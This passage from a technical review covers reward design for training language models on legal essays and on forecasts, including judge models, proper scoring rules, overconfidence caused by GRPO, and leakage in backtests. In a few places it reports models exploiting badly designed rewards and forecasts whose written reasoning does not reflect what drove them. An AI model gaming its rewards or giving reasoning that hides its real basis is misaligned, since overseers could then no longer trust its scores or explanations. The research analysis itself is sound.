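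| Decision | Predicting a sentence | 87.5 | 96.1 | 76.7 | 85.5 |
| Writing | Drafting an indictment | 82.7 | 85.5 | 75.4 | 78.2 |

Giving judges reference answers raised their accuracy by only 2 to 3 points on analysis and writing, the tasks most like a legal essay. Reference answers helped much more on understanding and decision tasks, where a judge can compare facts or outcomes directly. Asking judges to write their own criteria first, a simple form of rubric scoring, didn't reliably help. Claude's overall accuracy fell by about a point, and Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on writing tasks fell from 72% to 53%.

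These figures probably overstate how well the judges perform. Huang and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and dropped those where the human disagreed with the automatic ranking. During training, the answers all come from one model and may be much closer in quality. The better answer was also longer on average, by 48% for analysis and 88% for decisions, so a judge that favors long answers would have an advantage.

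The researchers did check that good judges help in choosing answers. A small model wrote four answers to each of 100 questions from two other legal benchmarks, and each judge picked one. With the best judge, the average score rose from 51.0 to 54.3, and the ranking of ten judges on this test closely matched their ranking on LegalRewardBench. But choosing among four answers doesn't change the model that wrote them, so this experiment can't detect reward hacking.

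Huang and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75.7% to 79.0% by training it on 39,000 pairs of legal answers. Giving the untrained model a reference answer instead raised its accuracy more, to 82.3%.

### Reading a statute and reasoning from it

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, trained reward models to prefer answers that the supplied documents support, and to prefer a refusal when the documents don't contain the answer. Their benchmark is also called LegalRewardBench, but it is a different one, and its labels came only from judge models. The legal training pairs came from criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, and the researchers added non-legal pairs.

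In tests on American law, the accuracy of a reward model based on Ministral-8B rose from 54.2% to 70.4% on yes-or-no questions about housing statutes and from 56.4% to 60.7% on bar-exam questions.

Both tests supply legal text. A housing question mostly requires the model to decide whether the statute supports a conclusion, while a bar-exam question also requires it to apply a rule to a complicated set of facts, where several conclusions may look plausible. Checking an answer against a text is a skill that a model could learn from Australian cases and use on American ones. Franzone and colleagues suggest that this skill transfers more easily than legal reasoning.

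The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. Before training, the Ministral model answered "Yes" to almost every housing question and got only 0.3% of the questions whose correct answer was "No" right. After training, it got 74% of those right but only 61% of the "Yes" questions, so some of the gain may come from losing its bias toward "Yes". The bar-exam gain is small enough to be due to chance. Two Qwen models gained less than 3 points on housing and less than 1 on the bar exam. The general pairs may also account for some of the improvement, since training on them alone raised the Ministral model's score on the Victorian benchmark by 8.3 points, compared with 2.6 for the original legal pairs alone.

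Shin's results support the same distinction. XLaw correctly judged 65% of statements about Japan's Civil Code from memory, 80% with searching and 81% when Shin supplied the correct article. Even with the right text, the model misjudged about one statement in five. A reward for staying close to the sources could reduce invented law without fixing those errors.

### What lawyers would have to grade

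To trust a gain measured by a judge model, a researcher needs lawyers to compare essays the model wrote before and after training. Both sets should answer the same questions, which the model hasn't trained on, and the lawyers shouldn't know which set an essay came from or how the judge model scored it. They should score the issue, the rule, the application and the counterarguments separately, so that a gain in form isn't mistaken for a gain in reasoning. They should also look up every citation. The essays must be sampled at random, because checking only those the judge model scored highly would miss good ones that it scored low.

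LEXam's figures allow a rough estimate of the work. Each answer took a lawyer about 12 minutes, so a pair takes 24. If errors follow a bell curve, an average difference of 1.95 points between lawyers means that one lawyer's before-and-after difference has a standard deviation of about 2.44 points from grading error alone. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the usual 5% significance level,

number of questions = (2.8 × 2.44 / gain)²

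| True gain on a 100-point scale | Questions | Lawyer hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 47 | 19 |
| 5 points | 187 | 75 |
| 2 points | 1,167 | 467 |

These are minimums, because training will help with some questions more than others. A second lawyer should also grade part of the sample to show how much the two graders disagree.

Lawyers can't realistically provide the reward, because a training step with 32 questions and 16 answers to each would take about 100 hours to grade. They can audit the judge, but an audit before training can't detect reward hacking that starts later. A sensible schedule would be to compare the judge's grades with the lawyers' early in training, around the middle and at the end, and also whenever essays suddenly get longer or cite many more authorities. If the judge's grades show a 10-point gain and the lawyers' grades show a 2-point gain, the researcher should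 report the 2-point gain and stop training on that judge.

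## Turning forecasts into rewards

Grading a forecast doesn't require a lawyer or a physician once the outcome is known. But a mathematics problem has the same answer on every attempt, whereas a forecast event could have turned out either way, so the outcome alone is a poor guide to whether the forecast was good. If a model gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning and the candidate loses, the forecast may still have been exactly right, because events with a 70% chance don't happen 30% of the time. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a forecast of 0.7 can be calibrated only in aggregate.

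We can therefore check a forecast's outcome with nearly no error, but that outcome is a very noisy measure of how accurate the model's stated probability was. A useful reward has to be highest on average when the model reports the true probability, meaning how often the event would happen given the information available at the time of the forecast. On a single question, it will still often give a worse forecast a higher reward.

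### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let p be the forecast and y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Brier score = (p − y)²

logarithmic score = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

A lower Brier score is better, so developers use its negative as the reward. The logarithmic score is already negative, and higher is better.

If the event has true probability q, the expected Brier score is

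q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) comes from the uncertainty of the event and does not depend on the forecast. The other term is zero only when p = q, so reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. This is also true of the logarithmic score, because the slope of its expected value, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q. Both scores are therefore proper scoring rules.

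Some reasonable-looking penalties, such as absolute error |p − y|, are not proper. With q = 0.7, the expected absolute error is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1. A model trained on this penalty would learn to forecast 100% for every event with a 70% chance of happening.

The two proper scores differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If an event doesn't happen, forecasts of 0.99 and 0.999 get almost the same Brier score, 0.98 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the forecast approaches 1.

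### How little one outcome reveals

If an event has a true probability of 0.7, a model that forecasts 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while one that forecasts 0.9 has an expected score of 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25.

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.9 is worse than one of 0.7, but it gets the better (lower) score 70% of the time. When the event happens, the 0.9 forecast scores 0.01 and the 0.7 forecast scores 0.09. When it doesn't, they score 0.81 and 0.49. The overconfident forecast is therefore better by 0.08 in the first case and worse by 0.32 in the second. On one question, its score is worse by 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.40 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.18.

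Averaging over n independent questions divides that standard deviation by √n. The expected difference reaches two standard errors when

n = (2 × 0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 84

Even with 84 questions, about half of all such comparisons would show a difference smaller than two standard errors. Having an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level takes about 165 questions. Smaller errors take many more. The number of questions needed for a difference of two standard errors is n = 16q(1 − q)/(p − q)², so telling a forecast of 0.75 from one of 0.70 takes 1,344. The questions also have to be independent, which rules out using 84 questions about the same election.

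### Rewards that ignore confidence

A simpler reward would be 1 when the side that the model considers more likely turns out to be right, and 0 otherwise. If the true probability is 0.7, forecasts of 0.51, 0.70 and 0.99 all receive an average reward of 0.7, so this reward does not train the model to state an accurate confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that when a model gives an answer and a confidence, a reward based only on correctness is the same for an accurate confidence as for any other.

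A model's stated confidence can become less accurate when training doesn't reward it for being accurate. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, rewarding only correct answers. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

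A model can have better information about its own reliability than its stated confidence suggests. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developers had trained for forecasting by reinforcement learning. The model was overconfident, but simple classifiers that used its internal activity estimated its chance of being right with much less calibration error.

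### Why dividing by the standard deviation causes overconfidence

GRPO can make a proper scoring rule improper because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. In mathematics, this division changes how much a question counts but not which answer is best, because the right answer is the same in every group. In forecasting, the standard deviation depends on which outcome occurred, so the division can also change which forecast is best.

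Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and half the forecasts in a group are 0.7 and half are 0.9. The reward is the negative Brier score.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9 without division | Advantage of 0.9 with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
| Event does not happen | 30% | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
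| Average | | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.40 |

Without division, the rare large loss outweighs the frequent small gains, so training favours a forecast of 0.7. Division makes the loss and the gains the same size, so training favours whichever forecast scores higher more often, which is 0.9.

The problem gets worse as training goes on. If the sampled forecasts lie close together around p, the standard deviation of their Brier rewards is roughly proportional to 1 − p when the event happens and to p when it doesn't. Dividing by it moves the most rewarding forecast to the one with

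odds = true odds × odds of the current forecasts

A model that already gives the correct 0.70 is pushed toward 0.84, then toward 0.93, and eventually toward certainty.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) derived this bias in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* and tested it with the logarithmic score. In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, a model trained with GRPO ended up forecasting either 0.01 or 0.99, the most extreme values allowed, for every kind. They also trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a cell's pattern of gene activity. The table shows expected calibration error for both experiments and accuracy for the second, counting a forecast as accurate if it is on the right side of 50%.

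| Method | What it subtracts from each reward | Divides by standard deviation | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Group average | Yes | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | Group average | No | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | Average of the other answers | No | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | A second model's estimate | No | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

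All four methods have nearly the same accuracy, so a researcher who reported only accuracy would miss the damage entirely.

Bereket and Leskovec calculated that GRPO's bias would be similar with the Brier score, but they did not train a model on it. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did so in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, using questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 7.9% were below 10% or above 90%. An extreme forecast isn't necessarily a mistake, because some market questions have near-certain answers. But in one answer, the model wrote "unless I'm missing something" and then gave a probability of 1.

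Removing the division also lets unusually large errors produce large updates, which can make training unstable. The model trained without the division sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote sentence fragments. The researchers added penalties for gibberish, unexpected languages and missing explanations when they trained on a larger set of questions.

They also tried ReMax, which also subtracts a baseline from the reward without dividing, and used a learned estimate of the reward as the baseline. Among the models trained on 10,000 questions, the ReMax model had the best Brier score (0.199) and the lowest calibration error (0.067). But the ReMax run also used twice the learning rate, so the baseline may not be the reason it did best.

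### Does the choice of proper score matter?

All proper scoring rules have the same best forecast, but they differ in how strongly they penalise particular errors. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved news questions with five different rules. They used undivided advantages. They also dropped the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, because training with that penalty no longer maximises the scoring rule alone.

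On 965 test questions, the Brier score fell from 0.186 before training to 0.165 with either the Brier or the logarithmic reward. Calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.057 with the Brier reward and to 0.043 with the logarithmic one. Results also varied between repeated runs, so these small differences between the two rewards are not a good reason to prefer one.

A rule called Beta(8,8) did worst, with a Brier score of 0.173 and a calibration error of 0.095. It puts most of its weight on forecasts near 0.5, so forecasts of 0.05 and 0.15 get almost the same reward. Because only about 27% of the training events happened, many forecasts probably fell in the range where this rule gives little training signal.

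Because of that low rate, some of the other gains may simply come from the model learning that most such questions resolve "no". In the test set, 28.5% of events happened, so forecasting 0.285 every time would have scored 0.204. Training did shift the model's forecasts toward lower probabilities. The model's ability to rank events improved less. Before training, an event that happened had a 72.5% chance of receiving a higher forecast than one that didn't, and the best reward raised this to 75.1%.

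### Confidence in an answer the model chooses

A yes-or-no forecaster states the probability of an event that someone else has specified. Many other tasks require a model to choose an answer, such as a diagnosis or the winner of an election, and then say how likely it is to be right. Damani and colleagues designed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR, for such tasks. If r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

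RLCR reward = r − (c − r)²

If an answer has probability a of being right and the model reports c = a, the expected reward is a − a(1 − a) = a², so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward.

The correctness term removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers with a stated confidence of 0. Under the Brier term alone, such an answer earns 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.25 on average. Adding the correctness term raises the honest answer's average reward to 0.25 and leaves the wrong answer's reward at 0.

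Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score brings the problem back, because the reward for the honest answer would be 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19. Giving the Brier term too much weight does the same. Tan and colleagues prove that its weight must not exceed that of the correctness term, and they found that models exploited badly designed rewards in this way on real question sets.

In Damani and colleagues' main experiment, calibration error was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with training on correctness alone, while accuracy was 62.1% and 63.0%, respectively. On the six other sets of questions, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.21 instead of 0.46, and its accuracy was about 2 points higher. Its better calibration thus carried over to questions unlike those in training, whereas training on correctness alone had made calibration on those questions worse.

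*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration. Suppose a model is overconfident on average, but its confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones. An update that improves accuracy makes the confident answers more likely, while one that improves calibration makes them less likely because the model's average confidence is too high. Damani and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it shows which behaviour earns the most reward, and the conflict is between the updates that lead to that behaviour.

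How much this reduces accuracy is less clear. On the 2024 AIME, Ma and colleagues' model scored 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with GRPO. But averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, the scores were 56.5% and 57.4%, and RLCR did better on three of the five. The GRPO model in this comparison also had to state its confidence. Without that requirement it averaged 60.4%, so RLCR appears to lower average accuracy by about 1 point or 4, depending on which GRPO model it is compared with.

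Ma and colleagues' own method, DCPO, averaged 60.8%, with a calibration error of 0.128 compared with 0.139 for RLCR. It applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) describes another method with the same aim that also uses confidence the model states during its reasoning.

DCPO also reduces noise in the calibration reward by sampling eight answers to each problem and basing the model's confidence target partly on the share that are right. If five are right, that share is 62.5%, which is much more informative than a single verdict. Removing this part of the target lowered average accuracy from 60.8% to 58.7%. A forecaster can't get such a target by sampling more answers, because each event, such as an election, happens only once.

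### Past win rates in place of one result

Sports offer a partial substitute because similar situations recur. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate the win probability of the team with the ball during NFL football games. Rewarding forecasts for matching the final result failed. That result is a single draw from the probability the model is estimating, and it is the same for every play in a game.

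Singh and colleagues instead rewarded forecasts for agreeing with how often teams had won from similar game states. If teams won 140 of 200 comparable games, the target is 0.70 whether or not the team wins this time. When the true probability is 0.7, a single result coded as 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.46, while the win rate over 200 independent games has one of about 0.03. A squared-error reward based on that target would favour a forecast of 0.7 over 0.9 on every play, instead of only when the team loses. A fixed target would also avoid GRPO's distortion, because the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by, would no longer depend on who won.

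Narrow groups of comparable games contain few games, so their win rates are noisy. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns about such noise in this kind of reward. Broader groups give steadier win rates but may ignore something important, such as an injured quarterback.

The second problem, Singh and colleagues found, was that ordinary training made the model's written reasoning incoherent. Every token shares the reward for the final number, so training also reinforces a confused argument that happens to precede a high-scoring forecast. They solved this by masking the gradient, which means that only the tokens of the forecast, not those of the reasoning, contribute to updates. The model then kept writing reasoning that supported its forecast. They also trained a version that gave its forecast directly, without written reasoning.

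Coherent reasoning may not fully explain a forecast. Sarfati and colleagues removed influential news articles from Eternis-Forecaster's prompts. In 23% of the cases where the removal greatly affected the forecast, the written reasoning did not change to match. They also found that the forecast was largely settled before the reasoning began.

The version of the NFL model that predicted directly was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading general-purpose model with no special training. The market still had a slightly better Brier score, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live game information that the model did not receive.

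However, a simple table of past results and the general-purpose model both achieved the same Brier score as the trained model. The general-purpose model was less well calibrated, so it must have been somewhat better at telling likely wins from unlikely ones. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach calibrated probabilities when the target is steady, but weak evidence that this reward teaches insight beyond the historical averages the model is rewarded for matching.

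The method also requires many comparable cases. Hospitals may have records of thousands of patients with similar symptoms, and courts may have sentenced thousands of people for similar thefts. But a question about whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by March has few close precedents, so the reward for a forecast has to come mostly from the single outcome.

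## Training on resolved questions without revealing the future

Developers need thousands of outcomes to train a forecaster because each one provides so little information, and waiting for thousands of events is slow. Most developers instead use questions that have already been resolved and hide the outcomes from the model. For example, they might take a model whose training data end in June 2025, give it only the news from before an election that September, and ask who will win. Testing a forecaster on past events in this way is called backtesting.

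Leakage occurs when a model receives information about the outcome it is supposed to forecast. This makes the model look better than it is in a test, and in training it also rewards the model for spotting the answer instead of forecasting it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that leakage makes many claims about language-model forecasters hard to trust, and that good backtest results may not carry over to real forecasting.

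### Six steps and their leaks

| Step | How the outcome can leak | Check or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write or collect questions | The wording contains the answer, or the question exists only because something happened | Search the text for the answer, or write questions from earlier news only |
| 2. Fix the date of the forecast | The model's pretraining data include the outcome | Use events from after the model's release |
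| 3. Supply earlier information | Search returns articles that someone edited later or dated wrongly | Use archived copies, and have another model look for leaks |
| 4. Wait for or look up the outcome | Only questions that resolved early enter the dataset | Select questions by their scheduled closing date |
| 5. Score the forecast | Little risk if the scorer uses only the forecast and the outcome | Keep the model that looks up outcomes separate from the forecaster |
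| 6. Update the model | The model's parameters now carry information about the outcome | Test only on later questions |

Prediction markets supply few ready-made questions, and most have yes-or-no answers that a model can guess correctly half the time. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, instead had a language model write questions from about 248,000 news articles. More than 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained the answer. A second model rewrote these questions, which removed the answer from about 90% of them, and a program discarded the rest.

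They then trained Qwen3-8B on different versions of the data. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, while training on 30,000 questions without the leaks made it better. Training on 10,000 questions that passed every filter, including checks for ambiguity, improved it even more.

A question can also leak information about its answer without stating it. If a program writes "Which company will buy this airline by June?" from an article about the purchase, the answer can't be "none". A model trained on many such questions could learn that the events mentioned in questions usually happen. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) avoid this by writing each question from news published before the forecast date. A separate model then looks up what happened and discards questions it can't resolve with confidence. This filtering may still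 favour events that made the news.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* distinguishes leakage through the prompt from leakage through the model's pretraining data. The safest way to prevent pretraining leakage is to use events from after the model's release. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ALPHABET*, where their model came out in July 2025 and their forecast dates begin that August.

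Qwen3 is a less certain case because its developers have not published a cutoff date for its training data. Chandak and colleagues report that the models' own answers usually put it at October 2023 or June 2024, but the models were released in April 2025. *Future-as-Label* trained Qwen3-32B on forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025 and tested it on forecasts from February 2025 onwards, so the pretraining data could have included some of the outcomes. Before this training, the model scored little better than a constant forecast of 50%, which suggests that it wasn't using knowledge of the outcomes. Reinforcement learning might still have helped it recall some of them, much as exam training seems to help models recall medical facts.

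*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes three ways to detect this kind of leakage in models that read central-bank statements. Date-only probes test whether a model, given just a date, can report an outcome that it could know only from later text. Comparing a ladder of checkpoints, which are versions of a model with successive training cutoffs, can show whether accuracy improves once the training data could include the outcome. Membership scores estimate whether the model saw a particular document. None of these is conclusive. A model can beat chance by knowing how often an outcome usually occurs, and a single year has too few varied outcomes to show whether a model remembers individual quarters.

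Search engines can reveal the outcome of a resolved question because publishers update old articles and later events can affect the ranking of results. A search for an obscure politician may return far more results after the politician wins. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of a news archive and included only articles from at least a month before the question resolved. These articles still raised accuracy by 9% to 18%. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) gave models a tool for reading Wikipedia revisions, which can show a page as it stood on an earlier date. In their 2025 Polymarket experiment, Turtel and colleagues used a commercial search service and then had OpenAI's o3 flag test questions whose articles contained later information.

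Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen by December, and 20 of the events have happened by June. A developer who collects resolved questions in June gets only those 20, all answered yes. Turtel and colleagues therefore limited their test set to questions whose scheduled closing dates had passed when they built it.

The alternative is to train on questions that have not yet resolved and wait for the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with live questions such as whether the next day's high in Dallas would be 84–85°F. At 8 p.m. each day, the models made forecasts on questions due to resolve the next day, and the system stored their searches, reasoning and forecasts. The following evening, it looked up the outcomes, calculated the rewards and updated the models. It discarded the 35.65% of questions for which no outcome was available, including some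 that would have resolved a little later.

Once a model has trained on outcomes from December, testing it on events in November is no longer fair. Turtel and colleagues trained on their questions in chronological order and made only one pass, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting. All their test forecasts came after the last training question had resolved. Chandak and colleagues made five passes and found that the order of the questions made no notable difference, but they also tested on events later than those in training.

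Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions dated from August 2024 to December 2025, then tested it on a tournament from the second quarter of 2025. Some training questions therefore came from after the test period. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The test questions were new to the model, but some of the gain could come from learning during training what happened later in 2025.

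### Accuracy and calibration

The table summarises five experiments. Four rewarded forecasts with a proper scoring rule, and Chandak and colleagues added a reward for accuracy.

| Experiment | Model | Training questions | Reward | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | About 100,000, mostly machine-written | Brier | 1,265 Polymarket questions |
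| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | Logarithmic | 500 machine-written and 293 Metaculus questions |
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | About 52,000 open-ended, 2,000 yes-or-no | Accuracy plus Brier | 302 open-ended questions |
| Han and colleagues | Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters | Up to 500 a day for eight days | Brier | 500 live questions |
| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events, 3,965 forecasts | Brier | 230 events, 797 forecasts |

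A Brier score can improve through better calibration, better separation of likely events from unlikely ones, or both. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. A model that gives every event a 60% chance scores 0.30, and one that gives every event a 30% chance scores 0.21. The second model's lower score is much better, but the improvement comes only from calibration, since neither model separates likely events from unlikely ones.

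This is the standard decomposition of the score:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, and uncertainty depends only on how often events happen. In the example, uncertainty is 0.21, resolution is zero and the first model's miscalibration adds 0.09.

Squaring the expected calibration error gives a rough estimate of the miscalibration term. The estimate would be exact if the gap between forecast and frequency were the same at every confidence level. The last column uses this estimate to approximate how much of each Brier gain came from better calibration.

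| Model and test | Brier score | Calibration error | Gain from calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 | About 16% |
| Qwen3-32B, machine-written questions | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 | About 58% |
| Qwen3-32B, Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 | About 54% |

By this estimate, more than half of the large gains in *Future-as-Label* came from correcting the model's confidence, which is useful but a smaller achievement than learning to predict events. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which has about seven times as many parameters and scored 0.226 and 0.211 on the two tests. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model barely improved its forecasts, so sampling alone can't explain the gain.

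The Polymarket model started out better calibrated, so it had less to gain from improving its calibration. It scored 0.190 by combining seven forecasts per question, but a model trained with undivided GRPO did almost as well, at 0.192. Both beat OpenAI's o1, at 0.202, but not Polymarket's own prices, at 0.151. Training closed less than half the gap between the small model's starting score and the market's.

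Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster-8B to give an answer and the probability that it is right. They first tried the reward from Damani and colleagues' RLCR. Under that reward, a guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated with 5% confidence, receives only 0.05² = 0.0025 on average, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. The model answered "Unknown" this way on about 40% of questions. Adding another point for a correct answer raises the guess's average reward to 0.0525, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The new reward improved accuracy without worsening the Brier score. Rewarding accuracy alone made the Brier score worse than giving every answer a confidence of zero.

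On the 302 test questions, OpenForecaster-8B had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B and was more accurate than Qwen3-235B. The same training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 25 points, although that model started from a poor score.

Han and colleagues' models also improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration over eight days of live training. Live questions rule out most leakage, but these models could search prediction markets for the odds. A model that learned to find and copy those odds would improve on all three measures without getting better at judging evidence. Han and colleagues acknowledge that access to the odds is an advantage but did not measure its effect. Blocking market sites during training and testing would show how much this access matters.

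### Training an agent to research over time

Most of these models received their articles in advance. Ye and colleagues' system, AlphaBet, instead chooses its own searches, reads articles and can run calculations. It forecasts the same question on several dates before the event, each time using only articles available by then. Each forecast is rewarded separately once the outcome is known.

The table shows results from March to May 2026. Forecast-Dojo and FutureX are forecasting benchmarks. Their Brier scores add the squared errors for every possible answer, so they range from 0 to 2 and aren't comparable with the Brier scores above.

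| Model | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Forecast-Dojo Brier | FutureX accuracy | FutureX Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Trained on several dates, with a notebook | 49.3% | 0.630 | 55.2% | 0.545 |
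| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

AlphaBet's accuracy on Forecast-Dojo rose by 9 points, so it learned more than how to adjust its confidence. Letting it carry notes from one date to the next didn't help, perhaps because the reward for each forecast didn't depend on whether the notes improved later forecasts. The crowd still forecast better, giving the actual outcome on average (geometric mean) about 1.5 times as much probability as AlphaBet did and 2.1 times as much as the untrained model did.

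To separate better research from better judgment, Ye and colleagues saved the articles found by AlphaBet, the trained model, and by the untrained model. They then asked several models to forecast from each set without searching. Every model did better with AlphaBet's articles, but only by 0.011 to 0.016 on the Brier score. Given the same articles, AlphaBet beat the untrained model by about 0.06, and it led by 0.035 even with no articles. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning information into probabilities more accurately, partly because AlphaBet's default forecasts were better.

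Training on several dates per event may have helped partly because it gave the model 3,965 different situations to train on instead of 1,028. The events and the number of updates were the same in both versions. A comparison with training on 3,965 separate events, each forecast once, would show whether forecasting the same event repeatedly helps in itself.

### Transfer from forecasting practice

Training a model to forecast in one question format doesn't always improve its forecasts in another. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes-or-no questions, its Brier-based score on open-ended questions rose only from −0.009 to 0.004 (higher is better). Training on 20,000 open-ended questions instead raised the score to 0.086 but did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. A mixture of the two formats worked best overall.

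Han and colleagues had more success. They trained three models on yes-or-no questions, and all three improved on a benchmark that also includes multiple-choice and numerical questions. The models searched for their own information, a skill that may carry over between formats more easily.

Training on articles chosen in advance can also make a model worse at research. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with the OpenForecaster method and tested it as an agent. It used 8.3 tools per forecast, down from 12.4 before training. Its Brier score improved on FutureX but worsened on Forecast-Dojo.

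The best evidence that forecasting training transfers to other tasks is improved calibration. OpenForecaster-8B became better calibrated on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and on the general knowledge and science benchmarks MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. It had no access to articles in these tests. Damani and colleagues also found that a calibration reward helps on unfamiliar questions. A well-calibrated model can avoid some false statements by declining to answer when its confidence is low.

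A model can become better calibrated without learning more science. None of the five experiments tested open-ended medical or legal work, and we don't know whether practice on news events would help a model estimate the chance that its diagnosis is right or that an appeal will succeed. The experiments also didn't test whether learning to search for forecasting evidence improves other kinds of research.

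### Models against experts and markets

By late 2026, the best AI systems roughly matched expert forecasters on standard short-term questions. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system led the tournament and ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets.

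The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters answered different questions, in July 2024. ForecastBench adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure and that AI developers can now tailor systems to the known question types. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but both objections are reasonable. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

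Forecasters on ForecastBench also see the market price for each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what they would score by simply submitting it. The index for market questions is

index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score)

On ForecastBench's market questions, always answering 50% scores about 50, and copying the market price scores 70.9. In August 2026, Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for testing so many entries, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so a high score on these questions may depend heavily on seeing the price.

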